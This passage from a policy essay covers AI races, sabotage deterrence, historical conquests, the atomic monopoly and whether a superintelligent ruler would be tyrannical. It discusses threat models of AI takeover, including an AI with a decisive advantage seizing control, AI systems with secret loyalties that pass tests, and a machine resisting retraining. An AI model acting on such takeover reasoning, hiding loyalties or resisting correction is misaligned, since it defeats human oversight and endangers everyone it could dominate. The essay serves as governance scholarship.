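The number of targets would make an attack difficult. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory. Hacking also has limits. Abecassis notes that developers monitor training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version, and that the Stuxnet cyberattack probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects. This slows both countries, but he has yet to see it stop AI development altogether.

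The growth of computing power makes lasting damage harder to inflict. If a country's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate estimated for the world's stock, it doubles about every seven months. Seven months of deliveries would then replace every chip the country had, as long as it still had the buildings and electricity to house and run them. To do lasting damage, an attacker would also have to hit chip factories or power supplies. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply chain for months or years. They also say the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to shelter easily underground from missiles.

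However, even temporary sabotage can matter, because a seven-month delay would more than erase a four-month lead. The saboteur might then move ahead, and the former leader would have the same reason to sabotage it. This could keep two rivals level for some time without an agreement, but it would also mean repeated attacks between nuclear powers, any of which might escalate.

#### Escalation

Wildeford and Delaney think fear of escalation could make the threats hard to believe. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation. If so, the United States could dismiss China's threat and keep racing.

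Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. They accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. They are right about the source of the dangers, but it doesn't follow that planning for sabotage makes war less likely. Clear warnings and gradual steps might give leaders time to stop, but they might also accustom two nuclear powers to attacking each other's territory.

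MAIM's supporters also want data centres to remain open to attack. According to Delaney, a government that preferred MAIM to a race would build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and would stop short of the tightest cybersecurity so that rivals could watch. A government that preferred to race would bury the data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Washington seems unlikely to choose the first approach if it were ahead.

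The critics have suggested safer arrangements. Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. Outsiders can see these activities, so the line would be easier to enforce, but it would also delay some of AI's benefits. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes that the United States make itself harder to harm, whatever course AI takes. In the model, a country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have a lower d, and so less reason to attack.

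#### Putting numbers on it

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims, with the United States in the lead, and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70 per cent).
- China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- The United States backs down and does not risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

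Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly a 25 per cent chance that MAIM holds. More worryingly, the same figures give a 42 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6) that China seriously sabotages American AI, and about a 17 per cent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. These figures are based on one analyst's judgements. The 60 per cent estimate for sabotage looks high, because a six-month delay would probably require more than hacking, and nuclear powers have so far avoided open attacks on one another's most valuable industries.

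### What Washington and Beijing believe

Since so much depends on d, it matters what the two governments think superintelligence would do. American leaders often talk as if they were in a decisive race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, point out that his administration has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, at one stage allowing sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 under certain conditions. This suggests that the administration does not really believe the first superintelligence would rule the world.

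Chinese beliefs are harder to establish. The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, an American breakthrough could catch Beijing unprepared. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones, but offer no direct evidence.

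Beijing does have reasons to become more worried. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists regard mutual vulnerability as the basis of stability, so they would take any threat to China's nuclear deterrent seriously. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also publicly called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". An intelligence service that read this and then found signs of automated research in an American data centre might quickly revise its estimate of d.

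The public evidence therefore suggests that neither government yet believes in a decisive advantage strongly enough to risk nuclear war over it. This is reassuring about the near future but is little guide to what would happen once AI was visibly accelerating. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, raises the question of whether advisers should tell leaders how powerful AI may become or keep quiet, since the danger of preventive attack grows with leaders' belief in that power. But leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will also neglect the risk of losing control of it. A government that feared superintelligence would escape everyone's control would have reason to restrain its own project as well as its rival's, while one convinced only that the winner would rule the world would have reason to race or to attack.

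## What past conquests and the American atomic monopoly show

States have not always combined in time against a would-be ruler, so a lead in AI might produce a world ruler rather than more rivalry. In 221 BC the state of Qin conquered the last of its six main rivals and ended a system of independent Chinese states that had lasted more than four centuries.

### How Qin and Rome defeated their rivals

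The political scientist Victoria Hui compares ancient China from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815 in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), later expanded into a book (Hui 2005). In both regions, sovereign states made alliances and fought one another constantly. For about three centuries, the Chinese balance of power worked much as Waltz would expect. Five states sought supremacy, and all failed because of coalitions, overexpansion or internal quarrels.

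Qin was then a fairly weak state on the western edge of the system. From 356 BC its rulers adopted what Hui calls self-strengthening reforms, most of which other states had already tried less thoroughly. Officials chosen on merit replaced the nobility, and a new administration reached down to individual households. It gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything above subsistence and conscripted men into the army. Soldiers received land and honours for victory and faced torture or death for desertion. Hui attributes Qin's rise mainly to this organisation and to ruthless diplomacy rather than to better weapons.

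Before the reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of those 51. Its rivals formed alliances in response only eight times. Three of those alliances defeated Qin, but never decisively. The other six states also attacked each other in 27 of the 95 wars.

Qin worked hard to keep its rivals divided. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon his ally Qi. He did so, but Qin gave him only six *li*. In 247 BC an alliance under a general from Wei beat Qin's army. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance fell apart.

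Qin's rivals also recognised the danger late. Until 284 BC Qi looked at least as threatening, and Qin helped to turn the other states against Qi. By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and the other six states could not match it even together.

Hui argues that Europe escaped this fate partly because its would-be conquerors built weaker states. They hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices, so they could win battles but struggled to absorb conquered territory. Revolutionary France introduced conscription and direct rule, and Napoleon came close to dominating the continent. But allies supplied about half of the 600,000 men he assembled against Russia in 1812, whereas Qin is said to have raised as many from its own population to conquer Chu.

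The sociologist Dingxin Zhao considers any similarities between China and Europe superficial. In her review of his book *The Confucian Legalist State*, Hui replies that his analysis is very consistent with hers. They disagree about why Qin succeeded, but whoever is right, anarchy among Chinese states ended in hierarchy.

Rome is a similar case. In 264 BC it controlled most of Italy, and by 146 BC it had destroyed Carthage and had no equal left in the Mediterranean. The Greek historian Polybius wrote that Rome and its Italian allies could call on about 770,000 men in 225 BC. This reserve explains how Rome could lose perhaps 50,000 men in one day at Cannae in 216 BC and still raise new armies.

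Balancing also failed against Rome. The Carthaginian general Hannibal and Philip V of Macedon allied against Rome in 215 BC but never joined forces. In about 201 BC, Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome for help against Philip, who was closer and seemed more dangerous. By balancing against him, they brought Rome into Greece, and Rome eventually ruled them all.

### How often balancing fails

Qin and Rome are famous because they won, so they can't show how often such conquests happen. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) looked at eight cases from outside modern Europe, covering more than 2,000 years. They looked elsewhere because scholars had developed balance-of-power theory from European history, so more European evidence could not show that it applied anywhere else, as Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) explain in the companion book,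 *The Balance of Power in World History*. The book's cases include Assyria, ancient India, Greece and Persia, Mesoamerica before Columbus, China and Rome.

The researchers tested whether states respond to a threat of domination mainly by balancing, and whether systems therefore usually have two or more great powers of similar strength. Neither claim held up well. The researchers also used a larger set of historical data, and found that balanced and unbalanced systems had been about equally common. States often tried to balance, but they left the fighting to one another or disagreed about who was the main threat. The difficulty of governing conquered territory and the emergence of new powers from outside the system held back would-be rulers at least as much as balancing did.

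In a 2009 reply, Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni questioned whether the study had tested the theory fairly. A more basic problem for the question of world rule is that an unbalanced system need not have a ruler. The United States had no equal in the 1990s, but it could not give orders to Russia or China. The study found that about half of history was unbalanced, but anarchy has ended less often than that.

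Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject, including the one by Kaufman and colleagues, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, and thought a weaker version of the theory might be salvaged. As he summarizes it in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, this version separates the pressures Waltz described from the outcomes he predicted. Anarchy would still push states to balance, but they might fail. This fits the Chinese evidence well, but it offers little comfort to a state facing a rival's superintelligence.

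### Whether unification brought peace

The Confucian thinker Mencius believed that the ruler who unified China would be "the one who has no proclivity toward killing" (quoted in The American Interest's *How China Was Ruled*, 2008). Qin, the state that did unify China, killed defeated soldiers in huge numbers so that rival states could not recover.

After the wars between the Chinese states ended in 221 BC, Qin continued to demand a great deal from its people. The First Emperor sent armies beyond the old frontiers and imposed heavy taxes and forced labour. Hui points out that when obedience could mean starvation or death, people had little to lose by rebelling. Rebellions broke out across the empire in 209 BC, soon after the emperor's death, and the dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, 15 years after unification. A civil war followed until 202 BC. The winners founded the Han dynasty and kept much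 of Qin's administration, so the empire long outlasted Qin's ruling family.

Later civil wars in unified China were among the worst in history. In 755 the Tang general An Lushan rebelled, starting a war that lasted until 763. The government registered about 53 million people in 755 but only about 17 million in 764. Most historians reject some writers' claim that the difference of 36 million is the number of dead, because the government had lost control of whole provinces and could no longer count the people in them. The death toll is unknown but probably in the millions.

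Besides the Taiping Rebellion, Waltz's examples of bloodshed under hierarchy included the American Civil War, which killed about 600,000 people. He also cited Stalin's government, which killed millions of its own subjects in peacetime, a toll on the scale of a great war.

These examples show that hierarchy can be very violent, but not that it is usually as violent as anarchy. Rome's inner provinces had about two centuries of comparative peace after 27 BC, apart from a short civil war in AD 69 and some regional revolts. Between 235 and 284, however, the empire had more than 20 emperors, most of whom died violently. A proper comparison would need annual death rates under each kind of order, and the ancient records aren't good enough for that.

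Revolts like An Lushan's were also possible because rulers needed human generals and soldiers, who could turn against them. An army of obedient machines would remove much of that danger. This could make a world government more peaceful, but also leave its subjects more helpless.

### Wendt's inevitable world state

Wendt thinks that, in the long run, conflict itself will bring about a more stable kind of unity. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, predicted a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, and guessed that it would take 100 to 200 years. In his theory people and groups want others to recognise them as equals with rights, and will fight to get this. Anarchy lets them fight, but it also encourages states to develop more destructive weapons, which make the fighting harder to bear. The world therefore tends to move through five stages:

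1. States treat one another as enemies and may conquer each other.
2. They accept one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. They settle disputes peacefully but have no duty to help a member that is attacked.
4. They defend one another, but each can still leave and rearm.
5. A world state makes everyone's rights enforceable.

Wendt argues that only the last stage is stable. States may skip stages or slip back, but the remaining problems will eventually push them forward again. Conquest could be a shortcut, but only if the conqueror accepted the conquered as equals. Otherwise they would sooner or later try to break away.

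The great powers have the most to lose from a world state. Wendt expects them to accept one because ever more destructive weapons will spread to smaller states and to groups such as al-Qaeda, until the strong feel safer under a common law. A decisive strategic advantage would remove this pressure, since the weak could no longer threaten the state that held it, and that state would not need to treat anyone as an equal. Superintelligence might therefore produce a world state much sooner than Wendt expected while removing his main reason for thinking it would be fair.

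The main objection is that people can choose otherwise. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, argues that very little apart from death lies beyond human free will and social construction. This is awkward for Wendt, who was known for arguing that anarchy is what states make of it. He had already replied that choices affect how and how quickly the outcome is reached, but not the outcome itself.

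That reply isn't enough, because even if the first four stages are all unstable, the world could move back and forth between them for ever, or a world state could form and then break up. Wendt considered such a cycle and answered that a world state could prevent secession and would satisfy people's desire for recognition. But no world state has ever existed, so nobody can check whether he is right. Rome gave citizenship to nearly all its free inhabitants in AD 212, and its western half still broke apart in the fifth century.

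### The American atomic monopoly

From July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. No other state in modern times has been the sole owner of so powerful a weapon for so long. But the American arsenal was small for most of that time, according to figures the government later declassified:

| Year | Bombs in the American stockpile |
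|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

The armed forces could not have used even these bombs quickly. They stored the bombs in parts, and a team of about 39 people needed some two days to assemble one. In 1948 they had only about 30 aircraft that could carry them.

In May 1949 a committee of senior officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people, harm another 4 million, and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But the committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to seriously hinder a Red Army advance into Western Europe and the Middle East. The Soviet Union had just won the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people, ten times as many as the committee thought the attack might kill.

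Moscow had no atomic bombs to deter an American attack, but it could threaten to overrun America's allies, so the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition. The monopoly also gave the United States little power to coerce. During the monopoly, communists took over Czechoslovakia with Soviet support, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin. President Truman responded to the blockade by flying in supplies and sending bombers to Britain as a warning, although the bombers were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

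#### Russell's proposal

Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. Surprisingly, they included the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War and would later lead protests against nuclear weapons. From 1945 he argued that the Western powers should form an international government with sole control of atomic weapons and press the Soviet Union to join, threatening war if necessary.

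Russell expected Stalin to give way, but if he did not, Russell thought it better to fight before both sides had the bomb. In a private 1948 letter, he accepted that the Soviet army might overrun Western Europe, with terrible destruction, and still considered the war worth fighting for the sake of world government. He later denied having held such views, then admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had.

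Russell's conclusion depended on how likely he thought a later war was. If a war between two nuclear powers would be ten times as destructive as one fought during the monopoly, starting a war at once would do less expected damage only if the chance of the later war was above 10 per cent. Russell thought that without a world government it was close to certain. No such war has happened in the more than eighty years since Hiroshima. This doesn't prove the chance was low, since the world may have been lucky, but his near-certainty was unjustified. A government that feels sure a rival's superintelligence will enslave it could make the same mistake.

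#### Why the United States held back

The Harmon committee's findings suggest that the United States held back partly because an attack would probably not have worked. The country had also cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, so it could not have occupied the Soviet Union. Soldiers wanted to go home, and voters did not want another war.

Moral reluctance mattered too. During the Berlin blockade Truman refused to hand the atomic bombs over to the military, telling officials that the bombs killed women and children and were not ordinary military weapons. In the strategy paper NSC 68, in April 1950, his advisers rejected preventive war, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because the advisers doubted it would force a Soviet surrender. But this reluctance had limits, since in August 1945 the United States had used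 the only two atomic bombs it had ready against Japan within three days, in a war it was already winning.

American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one a few weeks after that estimate. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons and had tested a hydrogen device. If the CIA had been right, the monopoly would have become far more dangerous to the Soviet Union before it ended.

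The American atomic monopoly is weak evidence that a state with a decisive advantage would show restraint, because the United States never had one. It is better evidence that a leading state may hesitate, misjudge its lead and let a rival catch up. Washington also proposed to share control of atomic energy through the Baruch Plan, though on terms that Moscow would not accept.

### Why a government might refrain when an AI would not

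Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence* why people with a decisive advantage might not use it, and why the same considerations might not restrain an AI. His reasons fit the American case fairly well:

| Reason for restraint | The United States, 1945–1949 | An AI with a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| More power is not worth a large risk | The country was already rich and fairly safe | It might value every extra resource equally |
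| Some acts are wrong or unnecessary | Truman was reluctant to use the bomb again | It would have such limits only if its makers had instilled them |
| Success is uncertain | Planners doubted that bombing would bring surrender | It could judge its chances better |
| Many people must cooperate | Leaders needed soldiers, officials and voters | Its copies might all work for the same goal |
| Taking over is costly | War might have meant the loss of Western Europe | It might disarm its opponents cheaply |

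Whether an agent tries to seize control can depend heavily on its attitude to risk. Suppose an attempt has a 60 per cent chance of doubling the agent's resources and a 40 per cent chance of losing them all. An agent that values resources in direct proportion to their amount expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times the value of what it has now, so it makes the attempt. One that values them by their square root, as in the earlier example of bargaining states, expects only 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85 times the current value, so it does not. Bostrom observes that most people would refuse a coin toss to double or lose all they own, whereas an AI might be built to value additional resources just as much however many it already has.

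Nobody knows whether real AI systems will be like this. Developers might train an AI to have modest goals or follow strict rules, and a cautious AI might suspect that an apparent chance to take over was a test. Bostrom's comparison shows why human restraint is a poor guide to what an AI would do, but it doesn't show that an AI would attack.

The comparison is less reassuring about governments than it looks, because a president with an obedient superintelligence would also have much less uncertainty, need fewer people's cooperation and lose less by taking over. Only his scruples and his satisfaction with what he already had would be left to restrain him. His scruples might even lead him to take over if the AI could disarm a rival without killing anyone, since he could tell himself he was preventing a nuclear war.

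### How far the analogies reach

There are only a few cases, and most of the sources for the ancient ones come from the winners or were written long afterwards. The atomic monopoly is a single example under one president, and Stalin or Hitler might have used its four years very differently.

No ancient empire ruled the world. Rome bordered on Parthia, and China on the nomads of the steppe, so both had enemies who could raid them or support rebels. A government of the whole Earth would have no foreign neighbours unless people or machines had settled beyond the planet, so it would be free of one of the forces that Wohlforth and colleagues found had kept earlier empires in check.

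The advantages were also far smaller than the one superintelligence might bring. Qin's enemies fought with much the same weapons, and Rome could still lose an army in a single battle. Both conquests took more than a century, so their rivals had several generations to copy the conqueror or unite against it. They failed even so, which makes it hard to be confident that today's great powers would succeed in the months or years that a fast intelligence explosion would allow. But a state with nuclear missiles on submarines can still destroy the victor's cities after losing a war, which no ancient state could do.

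## Would a single ruler of the world be a tyrant?

To govern conquered peoples, Qin and Rome relied on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom could disobey. A group that ruled the world through superintelligence might need none of them. Whether it became a tyranny would then depend on whether anything else could restrain it.

### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920 the right-wing politician Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin with mutinous troops. Officials at the central bank refused to give him money, senior civil servants ignored his orders, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up after four days. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, a KGB special-forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

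This check has never been reliable. The regular German army also refused to defend the elected government against Kapp. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but other commanders obeyed, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. Still, a ruler who needs many people's help always runs some risk that they will refuse it.

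AI could remove that risk. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers to obey and keep quiet, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is about 12 per cent. Twenty copies of one AI system would probably all decide the same way, so if the system were as likely to comply as a single officer, the chance that all 20 copies did so would be about 90 per cent. The plotter could be more confident if he had trained the system himself.

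*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help someone seize power. In the first, a leader openly replaces people with AI systems that are loyal to him. A president could buy military robots that follow the commander-in-chief's instructions, as soldiers are supposed to, but have no duty to refuse unlawful orders. Each purchase might look like ordinary modernisation.

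In the second, someone gives AI systems a secret loyalty. The systems pass their tests and work normally for the army or the civil service until the plotter needs them. If AI systems also design their successors, a secretly loyal one could pass its loyalty on, and with each generation fewer people would be able to notice.

The third way depends on exclusive access. The head of an AI company or a government project might, for a time, be the only person able to use systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. He could then have more expert help than the government meant to regulate him. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders search it for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems.

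*Liberty by Design*, an essay on AI and democracy, calls employees who might refuse an order or alert the public "implicit guardrails". Most of these guardrails don't come from law, so they can disappear without any change in the law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II* similarly describes liberal democracy as the by-product of a balance between technologies that AI will almost certainly change.

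AI need not strengthen governments. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AI, governments, and free societies* that AI surveillance could make a state despotic, or that companies and other groups with powerful AI could make the state irrelevant. If one of those groups went on to rule the world, it wouldn't have even the remains of a constitution to limit it.

### Whether a democratic winner would stay a democracy

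Aschenbrenner hopes that the American constitution would restrain the United States if it won the race, but some writers on AI risk think the winner's constitution would make little difference. In their example, DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the superintelligence defeats the army. If Congress orders the programme head to hand over the system, he refuses. They argue that whoever controls the superintelligence can defeat any opposition, so democracy would survive only if that person allowed it to. They therefore expect a global dictatorship "by strong default", even if the AI does exactly what it is told.

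The weak point is the assumption that one official already has sole control of the AI. A real programme would have thousands of staff and several sites, and would depend on outsiders for chips and electricity. Until the AI could defeat the army, the army could arrest him. He would have to hide his plans while the system grew stronger, and the other people with access to it would have to miss what he was doing or agree to help. His best chance would be to have the AI made secretly loyal to him.

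But anyone who believes in a decisive strategic advantage should take the argument seriously. If a lead of a few months would let the United States defeat China, a similar lead would let one American company or agency defeat all the others. That should be easier, because China has its own army and nuclear weapons and Congress does not. Whoever controlled an advantage big enough to rule the world could also rule their own country, unless several groups inside it shared control.

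#### Dividing the technology

Supporters of the "strong default" argument accept that democracy might survive if AI progressed slowly. Control would have to be spread widely at every stage, and each new system would have to be too weak to overpower all the copies of the previous one.

A rough calculation shows what this requires. Suppose a faction holds a share c of a country's AI chips, and its new system does r times as much useful work per chip as the older systems that everyone else is running. The faction outweighs all the others combined if

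rc > 1 − c

A faction with 20 per cent of the chips would need a system more than four times as efficient, and one with 5 per cent would need a system more than 19 times as efficient. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure for software progress implies that efficiency roughly triples every year. At that rate, the faction with 20 per cent would need a lead of about 15 months, or only about six or seven weeks if research went ten times faster.

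This assumes that power adds up, which may be too optimistic, since one successful cyberattack might disable the other 80 per cent of the chips. Still, it suggests that dividing computing power would protect a democracy quite well at today's pace of research but poorly during an intelligence explosion.

Spreading AI widely also gives more people the means to misuse it, and supporters of the argument think that risk is probably too high. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) accepts that nobody should give an unverified stranger a system that could help make a pathogen, but argues that a democracy that centralises AI to beat China is competing at what an authoritarian state does best.

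Control can be divided without giving everyone access. *Locked Down*, an essay on AI security policy, recommends sharing control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside organisations. This would make a secret takeover harder. It would do less to stop a president whose party controlled the legislature and who could appoint the agencies' heads.

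#### The constitutional argument

People have long faced the problem of restraining a power stronger than themselves. In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney draws on republican writers from ancient Greece onward to describe a third kind of order besides anarchy and hierarchy. He calls it "negarchy", which Inoguchi (2008), in a review of the book, explains as an order that rests on mutual restraints. One of Deudney's examples is the United States before the Civil War, where the states had a common government but kept their own militias.

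In this theory, people are secure when something restrains violence. Sometimes geography or primitive weapons provide the restraint, and when new technology removes it, people have to build a replacement. Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied republican constitutionalism to the control of superintelligence in a 2024 article. Rendall and colleagues list them among the writers who have argued that whoever built superintelligence first could take over the world, so they don't underestimate the danger.

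The theory suggests that a world without great-power war would need only a set of authorities that could block one another, not a single ruler. It is less helpful on how to create such a system. Inoguchi asks how a world government could come about without the violence and rigid hierarchy that republicans want to avoid. The question is harder if one country already has superintelligence, because its government would have to create institutions that could block its own actions.

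The political economist Andrew Hall makes a more detailed case in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026). He concludes from the history of constitutions that power must be divided, and that the limits on it must be self-enforcing and outlast the people who set them up. He cites Frederick the Great of Prussia as a warning, because Frederick abolished torture and tolerated different religions but left no institution that could hold his successors to those policies.

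His example of a self-enforcing limit is England after the revolution of 1688. Earlier kings had often broken the terms of their loans. Later kings needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change those terms, and Parliament had shown it could remove a king. So kings had a selfish reason to keep the bargain.

Hall applies these lessons to Anthropic, which has published a "constitution" describing how its Claude models should behave. The document tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the constitution, and can change it at any time. Hall therefore calls it "enlightened absolutism, written down", and says much the same of similar documents from OpenAI and Google.

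As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to the company's safety tests and internal discussions. The board, or a petition by employees, could delay the release of a system for 90 days while independent experts reviewed it. A delay would help against a company that wanted to release something dangerous, but much less against one planning a coup, which could use the system internally and never release it. Hall admits that no outside body yet has the expertise for the job and that AI may advance faster than institutions can.

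The English example would be hard to reproduce, because Parliament could restrain the king only while it controlled money he needed. A government whose machines did all the work and all the fighting would not need anyone's consent to raise money. To restrain such a government, some other body would have to control something it could not do without, such as part of the computing power or one of the keys needed to retrain its AI. That body would also have to gain control before the government became strong enough to take it back.

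#### Machines that obey the law

AI systems could also act as a check on a would-be dictator. In the example of the 20 officers, copies of one system all make the same decision, which helps a plotter if the system is loyal to him. But if its makers have trained it to refuse unlawful orders, every copy will refuse them, and an army of machines could then be much harder to corrupt than an army of people.

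He might get round this by changing the law. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws by itself. Many of the Communist members were already in prison or in hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the hall. A machine deciding whether that law was valid would have needed political judgment as well as obedience to the rules. If it was allowed to overrule the government in such cases, and to resist retraining, people might be unable to correct it when it was wrong. It could also block improvements to today's kind of democracy.

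A more modest proposal is to give courts and legislatures their own AI systems. *Liberty by Design* argues that new laws will not control a government with superintelligence unless its overseers can use AI to check far more of what it does. A parliamentary committee that now reads a few hundred government documents a year could have its AI read all of the government's documents. This would only work if the committee's AI was nearly as capable as the government's and came from a supplier the government did not control.

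The "strong default" claim is therefore too confident about a country where several groups have similar AI and the checks are already in place. It is much more plausible if one secretive project pulls far ahead, which is also when a state would be most likely to gain power over the world.

### People outside the winning state

If the United States ruled the world and its democracy survived unharmed, the roughly 96 per cent of people who are not American would still live under a government they could not vote out.

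Democracies have ruled foreigners harshly before. In 427 BC the citizens of Athens voted to kill every man in the rebellious city of Mytilene and enslave the women and children. They changed their minds the next day and sent a second ship, which arrived just in time to stop the massacre. Eleven years later they killed the men of Melos and enslaved the women and children. Britain had given all its adult citizens the vote by 1928 but continued to rule India until 1947. Voters can restrain how their government treats people abroad, but only if they care enough to do so.

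The United States could give everyone a vote in a world government, but Americans would be a small minority of the voters and might not agree to that just after winning control of the world. They might accept a weaker arrangement in which other countries ran their own internal affairs under American rules on weapons and AI. People in those countries could have elections and civil liberties, but only as long as Washington permitted them.

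Countries such as Canada, South Korea and Brazil are unlikely to build superintelligence first. They could side with one of the superpowers and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins, a strategy some researchers call the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the patron must at least win, keep control of its AI and keep its word. If a country put the chances of these at 60, 80 and 70 per cent, the wager would have about a one-in-three chance of success (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

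The country has little influence over any of the three. It might help its patron win by supplying chips or sites for data centres, but if that speeds up the race, it may also make the patron's AI less safe. Once the patron has won, it no longer needs the help. The bargain between superpowers that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest gives each side a reason to insure itself against the other's victory, but the wager gives the patron no such reason, because the smaller country was never going to win.

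The wager could still be the best choice for a country that expects one superpower to win no matter what the country does. A generous patron would also lose almost nothing by leaving its allies alone, but the allies would have only its generosity to rely on.

The researchers who describe the wager propose an alternative in which middle powers unite to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The superpowers would not have to join at the start. Members would refuse to export AI hardware and software to non-members and would restrict imports of their AI services. If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, the penalties would grow from tighter export controls to sanctions, a broad embargo and finally full economic isolation.

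Middle powers control parts of the chip supply chain that both superpowers need. But under the plan, countries such as South Korea and the Netherlands would have to cut off the ally that protects them, and each would be tempted to let the others go first. The plan is most likely to work early, while a superpower still has more to lose from an embargo than it expects to gain from a few more months of research.

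### A kind master

Some people hope to avoid being ruled by other humans by giving power to an AI that cares about everyone. Suppose its makers succeed in aligning it, and it prevents war, cures diseases and almost never interferes with what people want to do. Whether these people would be free depends on what freedom is.

If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, people whose ruler leaves them alone are very free. The philosopher Philip Pettit instead defines freedom as non-domination, which means you are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with you arbitrarily, even if they never use it. A slave with a kind master may choose his own work and never be whipped, but he depends on the master's goodwill and can appeal to nobody if the master's mood changes.

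Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence. He starts from a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He argues that a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree however well it treated them, because it could interfere in their choices without regard to their interests. He concludes that making AI friendly would not solve the problem, and that people should stop trying to build superintelligence.

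Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, considers whether such domination would be so bad. Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI* raises the question of whether a friendly superintelligence that limited human freedom might still be preferable to having none. The answer depends on what people's lives are like without it. A woman living under a military dictatorship already has a cruel master. If a friendly AI overthrew the dictator and left her alone, she would still be subject to its power, but she would have good reason to welcome the change. A citizen of a well-run democracy would give up more under such an AI.

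The comparison with God in Luck's title also challenges Sparrow. A believer in an all-powerful God already accepts that a being nobody elected could interfere in anything, and most believers are not sorry that this being exists. If domination were always terrible, they should be. But believers usually think that God is good by nature and could not be otherwise, whereas an AI would be good only because its makers had got it right. If people under its power later discovered a mistake, they would have no remedy.

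Sparrow argues convincingly that something valuable would be missing under a friendly ruler. To show that the result would be disastrous, he would also need to argue that non-domination matters more than the peace, health and safety such a ruler might provide, and people who lack those things may reasonably disagree.

A ruler with enough power to enforce peace on every state would also have enough power to dominate them. Pettit argues that an ordinary government can have great power without dominating its citizens if they share equally in controlling it. So the question is whether people could control a superintelligence that governed them.

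### Six tests for a superintelligent authority

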